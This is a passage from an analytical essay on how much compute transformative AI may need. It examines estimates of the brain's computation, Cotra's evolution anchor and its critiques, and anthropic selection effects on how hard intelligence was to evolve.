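| The detailed simulation that their network imitates | perhaps 1e24 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than enough, partly because simpler models have predicted the firing of real neurons fairly well. Most of these tests used cells in a dish or in the retina, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to the rest of the brain.

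Learning is another large uncertainty. He guesses that it adds 1 to 100 operations per signal, since common learning procedures for artificial networks only about double or triple the computation needed to run them. He expects hormones, other slow chemical signals and the brain's non-neuronal cells to add little, because most of these act more slowly or less precisely than synapses.

All of this assumes that a cell matters only through the signals it sends to other cells, and that a fairly simple model can predict those signals. The obvious test would be to simulate a whole nervous system. Scientists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. This shows how little anyone understands about neurons, though Carlsmith doesn't think a lack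 of computing power is the main obstacle.

Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to find a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, measure the machine's computation and scale up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina. Eric Drexler, a researcher who used systems for vision, speech and translation, concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s was enough to match the brain. The method assumes that the machine does the same job as the brain region and that the rest of the brain is similar to that region. Carlsmith gives the method less weight because of these assumptions. Some network models of retinal neurons also suggest much higher figures.

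The brain's energy use may limit how much computation it can perform. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits a second. If each operation erases at least 16 bits, the brain can perform at most about 4e20 FLOP/s, which is below the upper figure of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

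Sanders, who studied the Landauer limit during his doctorate, disputes this and points out that a multiplication need not erase so many bits. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive either, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this kind of limit.

Carlsmith briefly mentions a fourth method, which estimates computation from the amount of communication between neurons. The group AI Impacts used it to get about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, a figure he did not check.

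### What one signal is worth

Carlsmith counts each signal arriving at a synapse as 1 to 100 operations. If there are about 1e15 signals a second, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate implies 100,000 to a million operations per signal. The two sides largely agree on the number of synapses, so nearly all of their dispute is over the number of operations per signal.

Their point about timing accounts for less of the gap than they suggest. Carlsmith does count decisions not to fire, since his estimate for neurons covers every time step, often 1,000 a second. That computation doesn't dominate his total because the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. Even if every synapse also needed one operation every millisecond, the total would be 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, well below 1e20.

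That leaves the complexity of neurons, for which Beniaguev and colleagues provide the main evidence. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and its firing to the millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers and did about ten million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is about 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2e21 for the whole brain.

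Carlsmith knew about this result but gave it limited weight. The brain may not need such precise predictions, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network might work. The difficulty came mostly from one type of receptor in the simulated neuron. Without its effects, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with a model that had fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, compared with millions in the earlier network. If the computation fell in proportion, the estimate for the whole brain would drop from about 2e21 to about 2e18 FLOP/s.

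A more basic problem with this kind of evidence is that predicting something can take far more computation than the thing itself usefully performs. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. As a better test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a living neuron to do something their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith says success would be very strong evidence for a high figure. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised him, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

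A brain estimate between 1e15 and 1e18 therefore seems easier to defend than one above 1e20. That range still spans three orders of magnitude, which become more than five in the training requirement under Cotra's formula.

### Whether AI has to work like a brain

People sometimes reply to high brain estimates that an AI need not copy neurons, just as planes don't flap their wings, and a developer who only wants the brain's abilities indeed doesn't need a faithful copy. The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on the level of detail. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that it could take anything from 1e15 FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 1e43 FLOP/s, for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. Participants at a workshop on brain emulation favoured a level of detail that would take between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s.

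Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this, and use the same comparison with planes. An AI could do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors, while a person uses billions of neurons. A call-centre worker's brain also has to maintain her sense of smell and athletic reflexes during a call, which an AI wouldn't need to do. But like Cotra, they think engineers usually do worse than evolution, so the first human-level AI might be much less efficient than a brain. They are at least 99% sure that if AI becomes as cheap as human labour by 2043, it will be because it needs far less computation than a brain.

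One commenter on the paper replied that if a signal at a synapse were worth a million operations, matching the human visual cortex should have taken millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used. Yet AI had already matched people on many visual tasks. Robots had also learned to walk and grasp objects with networks of only a few hundred thousand artificial neurons. The commenter argued that either the brain estimate is much too high or machines are already far more efficient than brains at these tasks, and that either way Allyn-Feuer and Sanders should have put more probability on low requirements.

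Sanders agreed that AI was already much better than people at some tasks, and said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain figure somewhat. Lowering it by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

The objection seems right about vision, but the paper's definition of AGI covers nearly all valuable work, so the computing power required depends on the hardest tasks. An AI could be a thousand times more efficient than a brain at recognising faces and much less efficient at running a company. This defence is weaker if transformative AI only has to be very good at research.

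### The claim that no amount would be enough

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that some finite amount of computation would be enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks large language models won't reach human-level intelligence, however much developers scale them up. He has long argued that a system trained to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world works, and he favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data.

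LeCun's claim is only about language models. He thinks human-level AI is possible, so he could consistently believe that a modest amount of compute would be enough with a better method, even if no amount would be enough with language models. Developers have also broadened what they mean by a language model, and many of these models now process images and learn from the results of their actions. As developers add such abilities, it becomes harder to say whether reaching human-level AI with these models would prove him wrong.

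Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a milder claim, giving a 40% chance that no algorithm available by 2043 will be able to learn nearly any human task with a realistic amount of time and compute. The commenter found it strange to treat this as a separate step, because more compute can often make up for worse algorithms. An unrealistic amount might be 1e45 FLOP, which belongs in the long tail with the other finite requirements.

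A forecaster who takes LeCun's view seriously gives it some probability, with no location on the scale. Call this share p, and let G(C) be the probability that C operations would be enough, assuming that some amount is. Then

Probability that C is enough = (1 − p) × G(C)

As C grows, this levels off at 1 − p rather than 100%. Suppose p is 30% and the rest of the probability is log-uniform from 1e27 to 1e37 FLOP. The median rises from 1e32 to about 1e34 FLOP, and the 80th percentile doesn't exist, because there is a 30% chance that no amount of compute is enough.

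The share also changes as developers train larger systems. If runs of up to 1e30 FLOP fail and the algorithms stay the same, p rises from 30% to 38%. If runs of up to 1e34 FLOP fail, it rises to 59%. Each failure rules out some finite requirements but not the possibility that no amount of computing power is enough, so a forecaster who began with a small doubt about the method could end up thinking it probably doesn't work.

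Better algorithms can bring a requirement of 1e34 closer by halving it, but half of an infinite requirement, the case p covers, is still infinite. Someone who agrees with LeCun therefore has to estimate the chance that researchers find a different method, and then how much compute that method would need. p also depends on which methods count. It could reasonably be large if only language models count, but it should be much smaller if the list includes every method that unlimited computing power would allow, because one of those is simulating evolution.

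## Whether evolution sets an upper bound

Intelligence has appeared at least once without anyone designing it. Natural selection started with animals that had a few dozen nerve cells and produced people several hundred million years later, using a finite amount of matter and energy. If that process amounted to some number of operations, a computer that performed as many should also be able to produce intelligence, even if researchers never learn how a brain works. That number would therefore be an upper bound on the compute required.

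The argument appeals to people who are unsure about the other biological comparisons. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) finds it particularly forceful and accepts that literally rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as people. But he doubts the estimate of how much computation that would take.

### How Cotra gets 1e41

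Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that all the world's nervous systems perform each second. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she assumes that neurons appeared when animals split from other complex organisms, about 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 1e16 seconds. (It is closer to 2e16, but a factor of two hardly matters here.)

For the computation per second, she uses nematodes, which make up a large share of all animals. Somewhere between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. With 1e21 worms, that makes 1e25 FLOP/s. The seven billion people alive when she was writing, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, add up to slightly less, 7e24. For most of evolutionary history there were no people, while tiny animals were probably about as common as they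 are now. She therefore treats the nematode as the average ancestor:

1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

At Grok 4's rate of about 1e18 operations per dollar, this would cost 1e23 dollars, or roughly a billion years of the world's current output.

The figure depends more than it appears to on the disputed estimate of the brain's computation. It assumes 10,000 operations per second for a worm's 7,500 synapses, or about one per synapse per second, and the same kind of count gives 1e15 FLOP/s for a human brain. Someone who follows Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in putting the brain at 1e20 FLOP/s should presumably raise the estimate for worms by the same factor, which would bring the total to 1e46 FLOP.

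Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She thought there was a case for lowering it, since engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly obvious ways. She left it unchanged partly because she might have missed some of the computation. The predecessors of neurons may have mattered, and for animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nerves. Lowering the anchor by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below her long-horizon anchor. That seemed odd to her, because the evolution anchor is supposed to describe a world in which researchers search less efficiently than they do with gradient descent.

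### Why she put only 10% above it

Cotra put 10% on requirements larger than this anchor predicts. She thought someone could defend 25%, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. She gave the anchor itself a separate weight of 10%. The anchor is a distribution with its median at 1e41 FLOP, so about half of that weight, or 5%, also lies above 1e41. Her probability that 1e41 FLOP would not be enough is therefore at least 15%.

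Her first reason is that machines had already learned several things that animals were under strong pressure to do well, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with vastly less computation than evolution used. Training AlphaStar took 1e23 FLOP, which all the animals on Earth together perform in less than a tenth of a second. If researchers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4 in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Its training is equivalent to a couple of seconds of evolution. The largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to less than two minutes.

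This is good evidence that researchers can beat evolution at many tasks, but weaker evidence about tasks that machines still can't do. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they start with the products of brains that had already evolved. Developers can use that text to reduce the computing power needed for training, but the reduction may not extend to abilities that models can't learn from that text.

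The second reason is that natural selection was very inefficient, which I discuss below. The third is that 1e41 FLOP is an enormous amount of computation, almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. It would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than the models of the time, on far more data than the trends implied it would need. For example, Cotra mentions a model that performs 1e18 FLOP per subjective second and has about as many parameters. By her formula, training it would take 1e41 FLOP if each data point lasted two or three days. She argues that experts who are pessimistic about deep learning are seldom thinking about training runs of this size, so their pessimism is little evidence about whether one would work.

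That is a fair reason not to be confident of failure, but it less clearly justifies 90% confidence in success, since nobody has any experience with such runs. Her estimate also assumes that developers have whatever data and environments they need, and most criticism of the bound concerns that assumption.

### The world the animals lived in

The 1e41 estimate covers only what happened inside nervous systems. Sempere objects that neurons respond to their surroundings, so working out what they would do requires simulating the surroundings too. To train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a computer had to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computing power, but simulating a planet might take a great deal.

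For comparison, he notes that the computer game Minecraft needs hardware that can perform about 5e11 FLOP/s, and that a £1.2 billion supercomputer built for weather forecasting, which only has to simulate the atmosphere, performs 6e16 FLOP/s. He did not convert these speeds into totals. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed the criticisms of the anchor during a mentorship programme in 2023, did so by assuming that the hardware runs for 1e16 seconds, which gives a total of 5e27 FLOP for Minecraft. For the atmosphere, they used an older machine with a peak speed of 4e13 FLOP/s, which gives 4e29 FLOP.

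Even that figure is too high for simulating the atmosphere, because the older machine simulated a day in about 25 minutes. Counting only the operations it needed lowers the total to about 5e27 FLOP, the same as the Minecraft estimate. Running the newer weather computer for the full 1e16 seconds would take 6e32 FLOP. All of these totals are negligible compared with 1e41 FLOP.

But these simulations are much too coarse to settle the question. Minecraft's world consists of blocks a metre wide, and weather models divide the air into cells that are kilometres across. Neither includes the food that even a worm would need. A simulated world in which animals could evolve needs detail wherever there are animals, so the computing power it requires depends on how many places or animals must be simulated in detail.

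One commenter on Sempere's post asked how much computation simulating the world could use before it changed the answer. If simulating nervous systems takes 1e25 FLOP for each simulated second, simulating the world could take another 4e24 without noticeably changing such a rough estimate. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5e14 square metres, that is roughly 1e10 FLOP/s per square metre. A square ten metres on each side would get about 1e12 FLOP/s, which the commenter compared to having its own high-end graphics card, and that seemed enough for a very detailed simulation.

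The answer changes if the computation has to follow the animals instead of the land.

| What the 4e24 FLOP/s is divided among | Number | FLOP/s for each |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of ten metres by ten metres | 5e12 | 8e11 |
| Human-sized animals | 1e10 | 4e14 |
| Nematodes | 1e21 | 4e3 |

A human-sized animal could have nearly photorealistic surroundings, but a worm would have only a few thousand operations a second for its surroundings. Giving every worm the computing power of a modest graphics card, 1e11 FLOP/s, would take 1e32 FLOP per simulated second and 1e48 FLOP in total. The commenter didn't think the worms mattered that much. That may well be right, but worms account for nearly all of Cotra's 1e41 FLOP. If they don't matter, the estimate should leave out their nervous systems as well as their surroundings.

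Other people found problems with the division into squares. Animals, water and air move from one square to the next, so the computers would have to keep exchanging information. The commenter had suggested saving computation where nothing lives, but this makes it harder to keep the world consistent and takes more memory. Another reply pointed out that simple organisms solve hard problems without neurons, for instance with their immune systems. Cotra's method doesn't count this work as part of the nervous systems, so it has to be counted as part of the environment, and people who picture the environment as physics and graphics will tend to forget it.

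The environment could also be much simpler than the Earth. One reply suggested that an AI might play fairly simple games for a very long time. It could play against copies of itself, so the games would get harder as it improved. Elsewhere in her report, Cotra noted that running a video game took about as much computation as running the agents that played it, and she expected the agents to account for most of the computation in future. If the two stayed equal, including the environment would only double the estimate of 1e41.

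How much this matters depends on the size of the error. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the problem with Sempere, thought an extra 10% would be within the model's precision, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of ten billion would be a disaster. Simple games would keep the error near the bottom of this scale, but a graphics card for every worm would raise it to a factor of ten million, near the top.

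Ahuja and Schmidt originally hoped to settle this by finding the simplest world that could produce intelligence. They gave up after about 15 hours, having found it hard to say how detailed or how large the world would need to be. A smaller world has fewer habitats and organisms, and therefore fewer mutations. They considered basing the level of detail on what human senses can perceive, but this would leave out microbes, which have affected human evolution even though people can't see them.

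They also noticed a more basic difficulty, which is that evolution is persuasive as a bound because it actually happened. Once someone replaces the Earth with a smaller or simpler world, history no longer guarantees the bound, and the estimate depends on a guess about what would have been enough.

### Simulating every atom

The safest way to avoid such guesses would be to leave nothing out. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by the pseudonymous Meandering Moose, argues that a true upper bound has to include the whole living world at the level of molecules.

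The argument begins with the difference between learning and evolving. When a child learns, activity in her neurons directly improves her brain, so it makes sense to count that activity and ignore her digestion. But her genes don't pass on what she has learned. Natural selection changes DNA, and her neurons affect that process only because they influence whether she survives and has children. Her heart, her stomach, predators and the weather influence that too. On this view, there is no reason to count neurons and leave out everything else.

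The post then estimates the number of atoms involved. A person contains about 1e28 atoms. Multiplying by 1e10 people, and by another million to allow for other life and the environment, gives 1e44. If each atom takes one operation per second for 1e16 seconds, the total is 1e60 FLOP. The post gives 1e40 atoms and a total of 1e70, but neither number follows from the factors it lists. Ahuja and Schmidt treat 1e70 as a probable typo and use 1e60.

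They think even the corrected figure is much too low for a real molecular simulation, because each atom affects the others around it. Molecular simulations also usually advance about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step, so one operation per atom per step would bring the total to 1e75. But they call the factor of a million arbitrary and doubt that every atom was relevant.

The post seems right that neurons have no special status in natural selection, but that doesn't mean a rerun of evolution has to track molecules. A heart matters to selection because it pumps blood, and a simulation could represent that with a few numbers. The same goes for most of the sea and the soil. Carlsmith's point about predicting hurricanes also applies here.

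A total of 1e60 is therefore probably a valid upper bound, or would be if simulating atoms took as little computation as the post assumes. It is also useless for forecasting, because nobody could ever run that much computation. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* suggests that developers will need far less, since they have working human brains to learn from. It concludes only that people should be less certain about when transformative AI will arrive.

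### Counting sunlight

Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla curve, proposed a limit based on energy instead. Life on Earth runs almost entirely on sunlight, and computation takes energy, so the amount of sunlight Earth has received limits how much computation life can have performed. Ahuja and Schmidt give his calculation in their review.

The Earth absorbs about 4e24 joules a year. The minimum energy for erasing a bit under Landauer's principle falls with temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of space, it is about 3e-23 joules, so a year of sunlight could erase about 1e47 bits. Erdil then reduces this number in four steps:

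- by two to three orders of magnitude, because a single operation probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- by four to five, because real physical systems don't reach the theoretical limit
- by two to three, because most of the energy does nothing for evolution
- by two, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin.

This leaves about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. Most of the reductions are judgements, so 1e45 is not a physical limit. The total ranges from 1e43 with the largest reductions to 1e46 with the smallest. With only the correction for temperature, a billion years of sunlight could erase about 1e54 bits, which is still too few for the 1e60 operations of the atomic simulation.

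Ahuja and Schmidt liked this approach because scientists know the amount of sunlight fairly precisely. They replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of people. One version divides the brain's energy use by the number of operations it performs, and the other divides the energy in a person's daily food by the same number. They assumed that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the average process on Earth, which would make the results upper bounds. The brain version gives 6e40 FLOP and the body version gives 2e40, since the body also uses energy for things other than computation. Both are a little below Cotra's 1e41.

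Estimates as low as 6e40 FLOP depend on more than the brain's efficiency. At 20 watts and 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 5e13 operations per joule. At that rate, the 4e33 joules of sunlight absorbed over a billion years would give 2e47 FLOP. Reaching 6e40 also requires assuming that only about one part in three million of the sunlight went into computation. That assumption isn't absurd. Plants capture roughly a thousandth of the sunlight, and if animals got a hundredth of that and used a hundredth of their share on their nervous systems, the total would be 2e40 FLOP. But the last two fractions are my own illustrative guesses, and the total is proportional to each of them.

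The agreement with Cotra is therefore weaker support than it seems, particularly because both methods also rely on an estimate of what a brain computes. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses vary much more than their upper bounds, from 2e37 FLOP for the body version to 9e37 for the brain version and 6e41 for the version that uses Landauer's principle.

Any of these totals may also be too low to serve as an upper bound on what developers need. The energy calculation limits the computation that animals can have performed, but simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself did. Ahuja and Schmidt think their estimates include all nervous activity and perhaps some other biological information processing, but probably not the computation needed to simulate the environment. The following table lists the estimates.

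| What the estimate counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Sunlight, at the efficiency of a human body | 2e40 |
| Sunlight, at the efficiency of a human brain | 6e40 |
| All nervous systems, from Cotra | 1e41 |
| Sunlight, with Erdil's reductions | 1e45 |
| All nervous systems, with a graphics card for each worm | 1e48 |
| Every atom, at one operation per second | 1e60 |

The more closely a simulation copies evolutionary history, the more confident one can be that it would work, but the more computation it needs. An estimate near 1e41 FLOP is low enough to be informative only because it leaves out things that evolution had, and including all of them would make the estimate too high to be informative.

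### Enough in principle and enough in practice

Even if the estimate of 1e41 FLOP is exactly right and a developer can pay for it, the developer still has to decide which designs to search. Evolution searched over genomes, which direct the growth of bodies and brains through chemistry that nobody fully understands. In a review of Cotra's report, summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin argues that a rerun of evolution would need a comparable space of possible designs. Brains have complicated loops of connections and change their structure during an animal's life, and she doesn't think researchers know how to specify a space that includes these features.

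If no design in the chosen space is intelligent, no amount of searching will find one that is. Even if one is, selection works only when small changes to a design can make it slightly better. Evolution had a space with this property, and a developer would have to find another. Lin proposes estimating how large the space is and then how much computing power it would take to search with various methods, up to checking designs one by one. Neither Lin nor Ahuja and Schmidt put a number on this, but Lin expects it to raise the computing power required.

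She also points out that the simulated brains need bodies that can sense the world and act on it. She doesn't expect this to hold up progress, given how good virtual reality has become, but she thinks it could make up a significant fraction of the cost.

Rerunning evolution would also take a long time, because an animal has to live before its descendants can, and a total in FLOP doesn't account for that order. If nervous systems update every hundredth of a second, 1e16 seconds of history contain 1e18 updates, one after another. A computer that took a millionth of a second over each update would need more than 30,000 years. To finish in ten years, it would have to complete each update in about a third of a billionth of a second. Light travels about ten centimetres in that time, so a computer the size of a data centre couldn't send a signal from one end to the other before the next update was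 due. Adding more chips would not help, because they can simulate more animals at once but can't simulate a generation before its parents.

In the discussion of Sempere's post, the commenter who had worked out how much compute the environment would need didn't see this as a problem, because the calculation was a thought experiment about whether so much computation would work if somebody could do it. The reply was that compute alone then can't predict dates, because a forecaster also has to ask whether anyone could use it in this way. Both are right, but they are answering different questions. A rerun that takes 30,000 years would prove that 1e41 FLOP is enough, but it wouldn't help anyone build transformative AI this century.

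Developers would look for something faster. They could use shorter lives or fewer generations, or they could follow Cotra and train an enormous neural network, whose training data they can process largely in parallel. These approaches seem much more practical, but evolution didn't use them, so its success doesn't show that they would work. That argument has to come from experience with machine learning, as it does for the other anchors.

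These arguments suggest that the requirement could be higher than 1e41, but the case that it could be lower is at least as strong, because evolution was very wasteful. It was not directed at producing intelligence, and most of the animals that lived were never going to lead to it. Cotra notes that population size depends on how many animals the habitat can support, not on how to use computation efficiently. Selection was also noisy, because chance events such as floods affected which animals survived. A developer could test for the desired ability directly and stop simulating a creature once the test was over.

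Ahuja and Schmidt add that evolution went through long periods in which little changed, or in which the changes had little to do with intelligence. A rerun of evolution could skip these periods if anyone knew which they were. But some periods that seem unimportant may have produced things that intelligence later depended on.

As a rough calculation, suppose the relevant population at any time was a billion animals with brains between a bee's and a mouse's, each performing 1e11 FLOP/s. Over the same 1e16 seconds, they would perform 1e36 FLOP, 100,000 times less than Cotra's figure. Cutting the time by nine-tenths would reduce the total by another factor of ten.

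Engineers also have a better method than natural selection. Gradient descent calculates how every parameter in a network should change, whereas selection relies on one data point from each animal's life. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thinks evolutionary methods are so inefficient that the evolution anchor deserves a weight of about 3% instead of 10%.

It seems more likely than not that these savings would exceed the computing power needed to simulate a world. But they also depart from what evolution did, so subtracting five orders of magnitude for waste requires judging what was wasted, just as adding seven for worms requires judging what a worm needs.

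### A ceiling or a place to put probability

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how a forecaster uses the number. The commenter who estimated the computing power needed to simulate the environment treated evolution as a loose upper bound. On that view, the requirement is probably well below 1e41, and the number is only a reason not to put most of one's probability far above it. If rerunning evolution would actually take 1e47, the upper bound is higher, but the reasons for expecting a much lower requirement are the same.

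Other people use the anchor as evidence that transformative AI will arrive this century even if deep learning disappoints. Their argument works only if 1e41 FLOP becomes affordable in that time, so an error of a few orders of magnitude is serious. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra's projections for the evolution anchor alone give a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2090, and the probability then levels off because she assumed limits to how far algorithms and hardware could improve. If the anchor were a million times higher, developers would probably not reach it this century.

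Cotra's full forecast gives the evolution anchor a 10% weight, so raising the anchor would barely change the median. Sempere therefore recommends small adjustments, of about 0.1% for someone who keeps careful track of a forecast and doesn't rely on evolution, and about 10% for someone who would replace the anchor's whole share with much later dates. People who rely mainly on evolution should adjust more.

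The ceiling affects a forecast more if the forecaster uses it to decide where to spread probability. For example, a forecaster might put 10% above the ceiling and spread the other 90% evenly over the orders of magnitude between 1e27 and the ceiling.

| Ceiling | Chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 30% | 1e32 |
| 1e41 | 19% | 6e34 |
| 1e47 | 14% | 1e38 |

Raising the ceiling from 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP adds more than three orders of magnitude to the median and cuts the probability that 1e30 FLOP would be enough by over a quarter. Facts about worms or sunlight have no bearing on whether a run of 1e30 FLOP would work, so this sensitivity looks like a fault in the method. A forecaster can avoid it by estimating the lower part of the range from other evidence and using evolution only to limit the upper tail.

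The argument still has some force as a limit on the tail. It gives forecasters a reason to think that a finite amount of computation would produce intelligence, and the plausible savings make about 1e41 a reasonable soft bound. A 10% probability that the requirement exceeds this bound seems low, given that it sets aside the environment and the search space. The 25% that Cotra called defensible seems easier to justify. Both figures assume that evolution would probably succeed if it ran again, but the only run anyone can observe is one that succeeded.

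## Whether our own existence makes evolution look too easy

Cotra's 1e41 FLOP is an upper bound only if evolution would usually succeed with that much computation. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that Earth's history can't establish this by itself, because of an observation selection effect. However rarely intelligence evolves, everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did.

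Suppose animals evolve on a million planets, their nervous systems perform 1e41 FLOP on each one, and intelligence appears on only one. The inhabitants of that planet add up the computation in their history and get 1e41 FLOP. But a developer who reran this history with different random mutations would have a one in a million chance of success. On average, it would take a million reruns, or 1e47 FLOP, to produce intelligence once. If intelligence had appeared on all the planets, their inhabitants would also get 1e41 FLOP, and this would be a correct estimate of the computation needed to produce intelligence.

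More generally, if evolution succeeds on a fraction p of planets, the average amount of computation per success is 1e41/p. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which p is one in 10^1000, which would make the bound useless. They were responding to the philosopher David Chalmers and to Moravec, who had argued that engineers could probably build human-level AI fairly soon because blind evolution had produced human intelligence.

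The problem doesn't arise for most of what evolution produced. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have existed on a planet without bats, so if sonar almost never evolved, they probably wouldn't find it on their own planet. Someone who thinks it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% of inhabited planets or on all of them should favour the second by 100 to 1 after learning that bats have it. On some views of how to reason about one's own existence, learning that people exist doesn't support the same inference about intelligence.

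### Two rules that disagree

The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption is the further claim that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, heads and tails were equally likely before you saw your room number. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people would be after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under self-indication, tails started out 100 times as likely as heads, because 100 times as many people would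 exist. Seeing your room number exactly cancels this advantage, so the odds are now even.

Now suppose you think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on all of the million planets or on only one. If the reference class is intelligent beings, self-sampling leaves the odds even, because every member of the class finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. Self-indication favours easy evolution by a million to one. You would reach the same odds if you had picked a planet at random in advance and then watched intelligence evolve there, so self-indication removes the selection effect entirely.

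Self-indication can overwhelm almost any other evidence. Suppose the biological evidence made the one in 10^1000 case a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the case is false.

Self-indication doesn't imply that evolution is as easy as possible. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years. If it were common and usually spread through space, aliens might have colonised the Earth before people evolved. Advanced civilisations might also run huge numbers of conscious simulations. The number of observers like us would then depend mainly on how much of the universe's resources such civilisations control. Intelligence could be several orders of magnitude rarer than one planet per solar system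 without reducing that number much.

Self-indication is hard to trust because it settles a question about biology with so little biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives a positive probability to infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain that those observers exist. Erdil, who raised the selection problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, doesn't think self-indication is justifiable. But self-sampling is awkward too, because its answer can depend on the reference class. If the class in the coin example includes only people who have already found themselves in the first ten rooms, the odds stay even.

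Philosophers haven't settled this dispute, so it seems unwise to rest an upper bound on self-indication alone. It would be better to look for evidence that also counts under self-sampling.

### What the timing can reveal

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth was within a factor of about two of the time the Earth stays habitable. He saw no reason for these times to be so similar, since one depends on biology and the other on the physics of the Sun. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would probably have appeared when the Earth was younger. If it typically took far longer than planets stay habitable, it would evolve on very few of them, and would tend to appear fairly late in their habitable periods. Carter preferred this second explanation and concluded that intelligence is rare.

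His model assumes that intelligence depends on a few hard steps, meaning necessary events that each take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. Suppose that n such steps must happen in order, that the planet is habitable for T years, and that each step has a small, constant chance per year, r, once the previous one has happened. Then

Chance of completing all n steps ≈ (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ) × Tⁿ / n!

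The chance per year stays the same, and each step is unlikely to happen at all, so any set of dates in the right order is about as likely as any other. On the planets that succeed, the steps therefore look like n dates picked at random and then sorted. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average date of the mth step:

Average date of step m = m × T / (n + 1)

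The rates affect the chance of success but have dropped out of the dates.

For example, suppose a planet is habitable for 6 billion years and intelligence requires three steps, which take an average of 60 billion, 600 billion and 1 trillion years. Dividing 6 billion years by each of these gives 0.1, 0.01 and 0.006. Multiplying these and dividing by 3!, which is 6, gives a one in a million chance of success. On the planets that succeed, the steps happen after an average of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 billion years, leaving another 1.5 billion years at the end. If every step took ten times as long on average, only one planet in a billion would succeed, but the steps on those planets would happen at the same average dates.

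The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking locks by trial and error. Suppose many people each have an hour to open five locks, and you hear only about those who succeed. Locks that would normally take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours all seem to have taken roughly the same fraction of an hour.

The habitable time left after the last step is evidence about the number of steps, n. On successful planets, the chance of finishing within a fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ. If the Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, people appeared about 80% of the way through.

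| Hard steps | Average time left, in billions of years | Chance of finishing at least as early as on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 2 in 10 billion |

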